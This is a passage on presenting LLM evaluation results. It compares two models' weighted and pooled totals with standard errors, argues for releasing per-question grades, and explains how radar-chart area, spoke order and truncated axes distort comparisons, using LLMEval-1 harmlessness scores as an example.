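| Dimension 3 | 150 | 70 (2.4) | 74 (2.4) | −4 (2.4) |
| Total, equal weights | 200 | 69.0 (3.6) | 67.3 (3.6) | 1.7 (3.6) |
| Total, pooled | 200 | 69.1 (2.1) | 72.1 (2.1) | −3.0 (2.1) |

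A leads with equal weights, but B leads in the pooled average. The errors show that chance could produce either lead, and that A's lead depends on ten questions.

Readers can use a table like this to try other weights, but to regroup the questions or change the values of the middle grades, they need the individual grades, labelled by question, model, grader and criterion. With these grades, they can also correct for graders' severity and calculate paired errors. If the questions must stay secret, the evaluator can replace them with code numbers and still release the grades.

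### How radar charts mislead

A radar chart draws each dimension as a spoke and joins a model's scores into a polygon. Readers naturally compare the areas of the polygons, but area is a poor measure of performance. With k evenly spaced spokes it is

area = ½ × sin(360° / k) × (S_1 × S_2 + S_2 × S_3 + … + S_k × S_1)

Doubling every score quadruples the area, so a model that scores 80 throughout looks four times as good as one that scores 40.

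The area of a radar chart also depends on the order of the spokes, because the formula multiplies neighbouring scores. Suppose a model scores 90 in three of six dimensions and 30 in the other three. The products add up to 23,400 if the strong dimensions are side by side and 16,200 if strong and weak dimensions alternate, so the first order makes the model's area 44% larger. A second model that scores 60 in all six dimensions gets 21,600 in either order, so the chart's designer can make either model look better without changing any scores.

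Starting a radar chart's spokes above zero exaggerates small differences further. On a spoke from 1 to 3 stars, LLMEval-1's harmlessness scores would nearly coincide. If the spoke ran from 2.8 to 3.0, Baichuan's score would be 82% of the way along it and ChatYuan-Large's only 13%. A radar chart also has no natural place for weights or standard errors. A chart with one row per dimension, a dot for each model and a line for its margin of error shows the same profile without these distortions.
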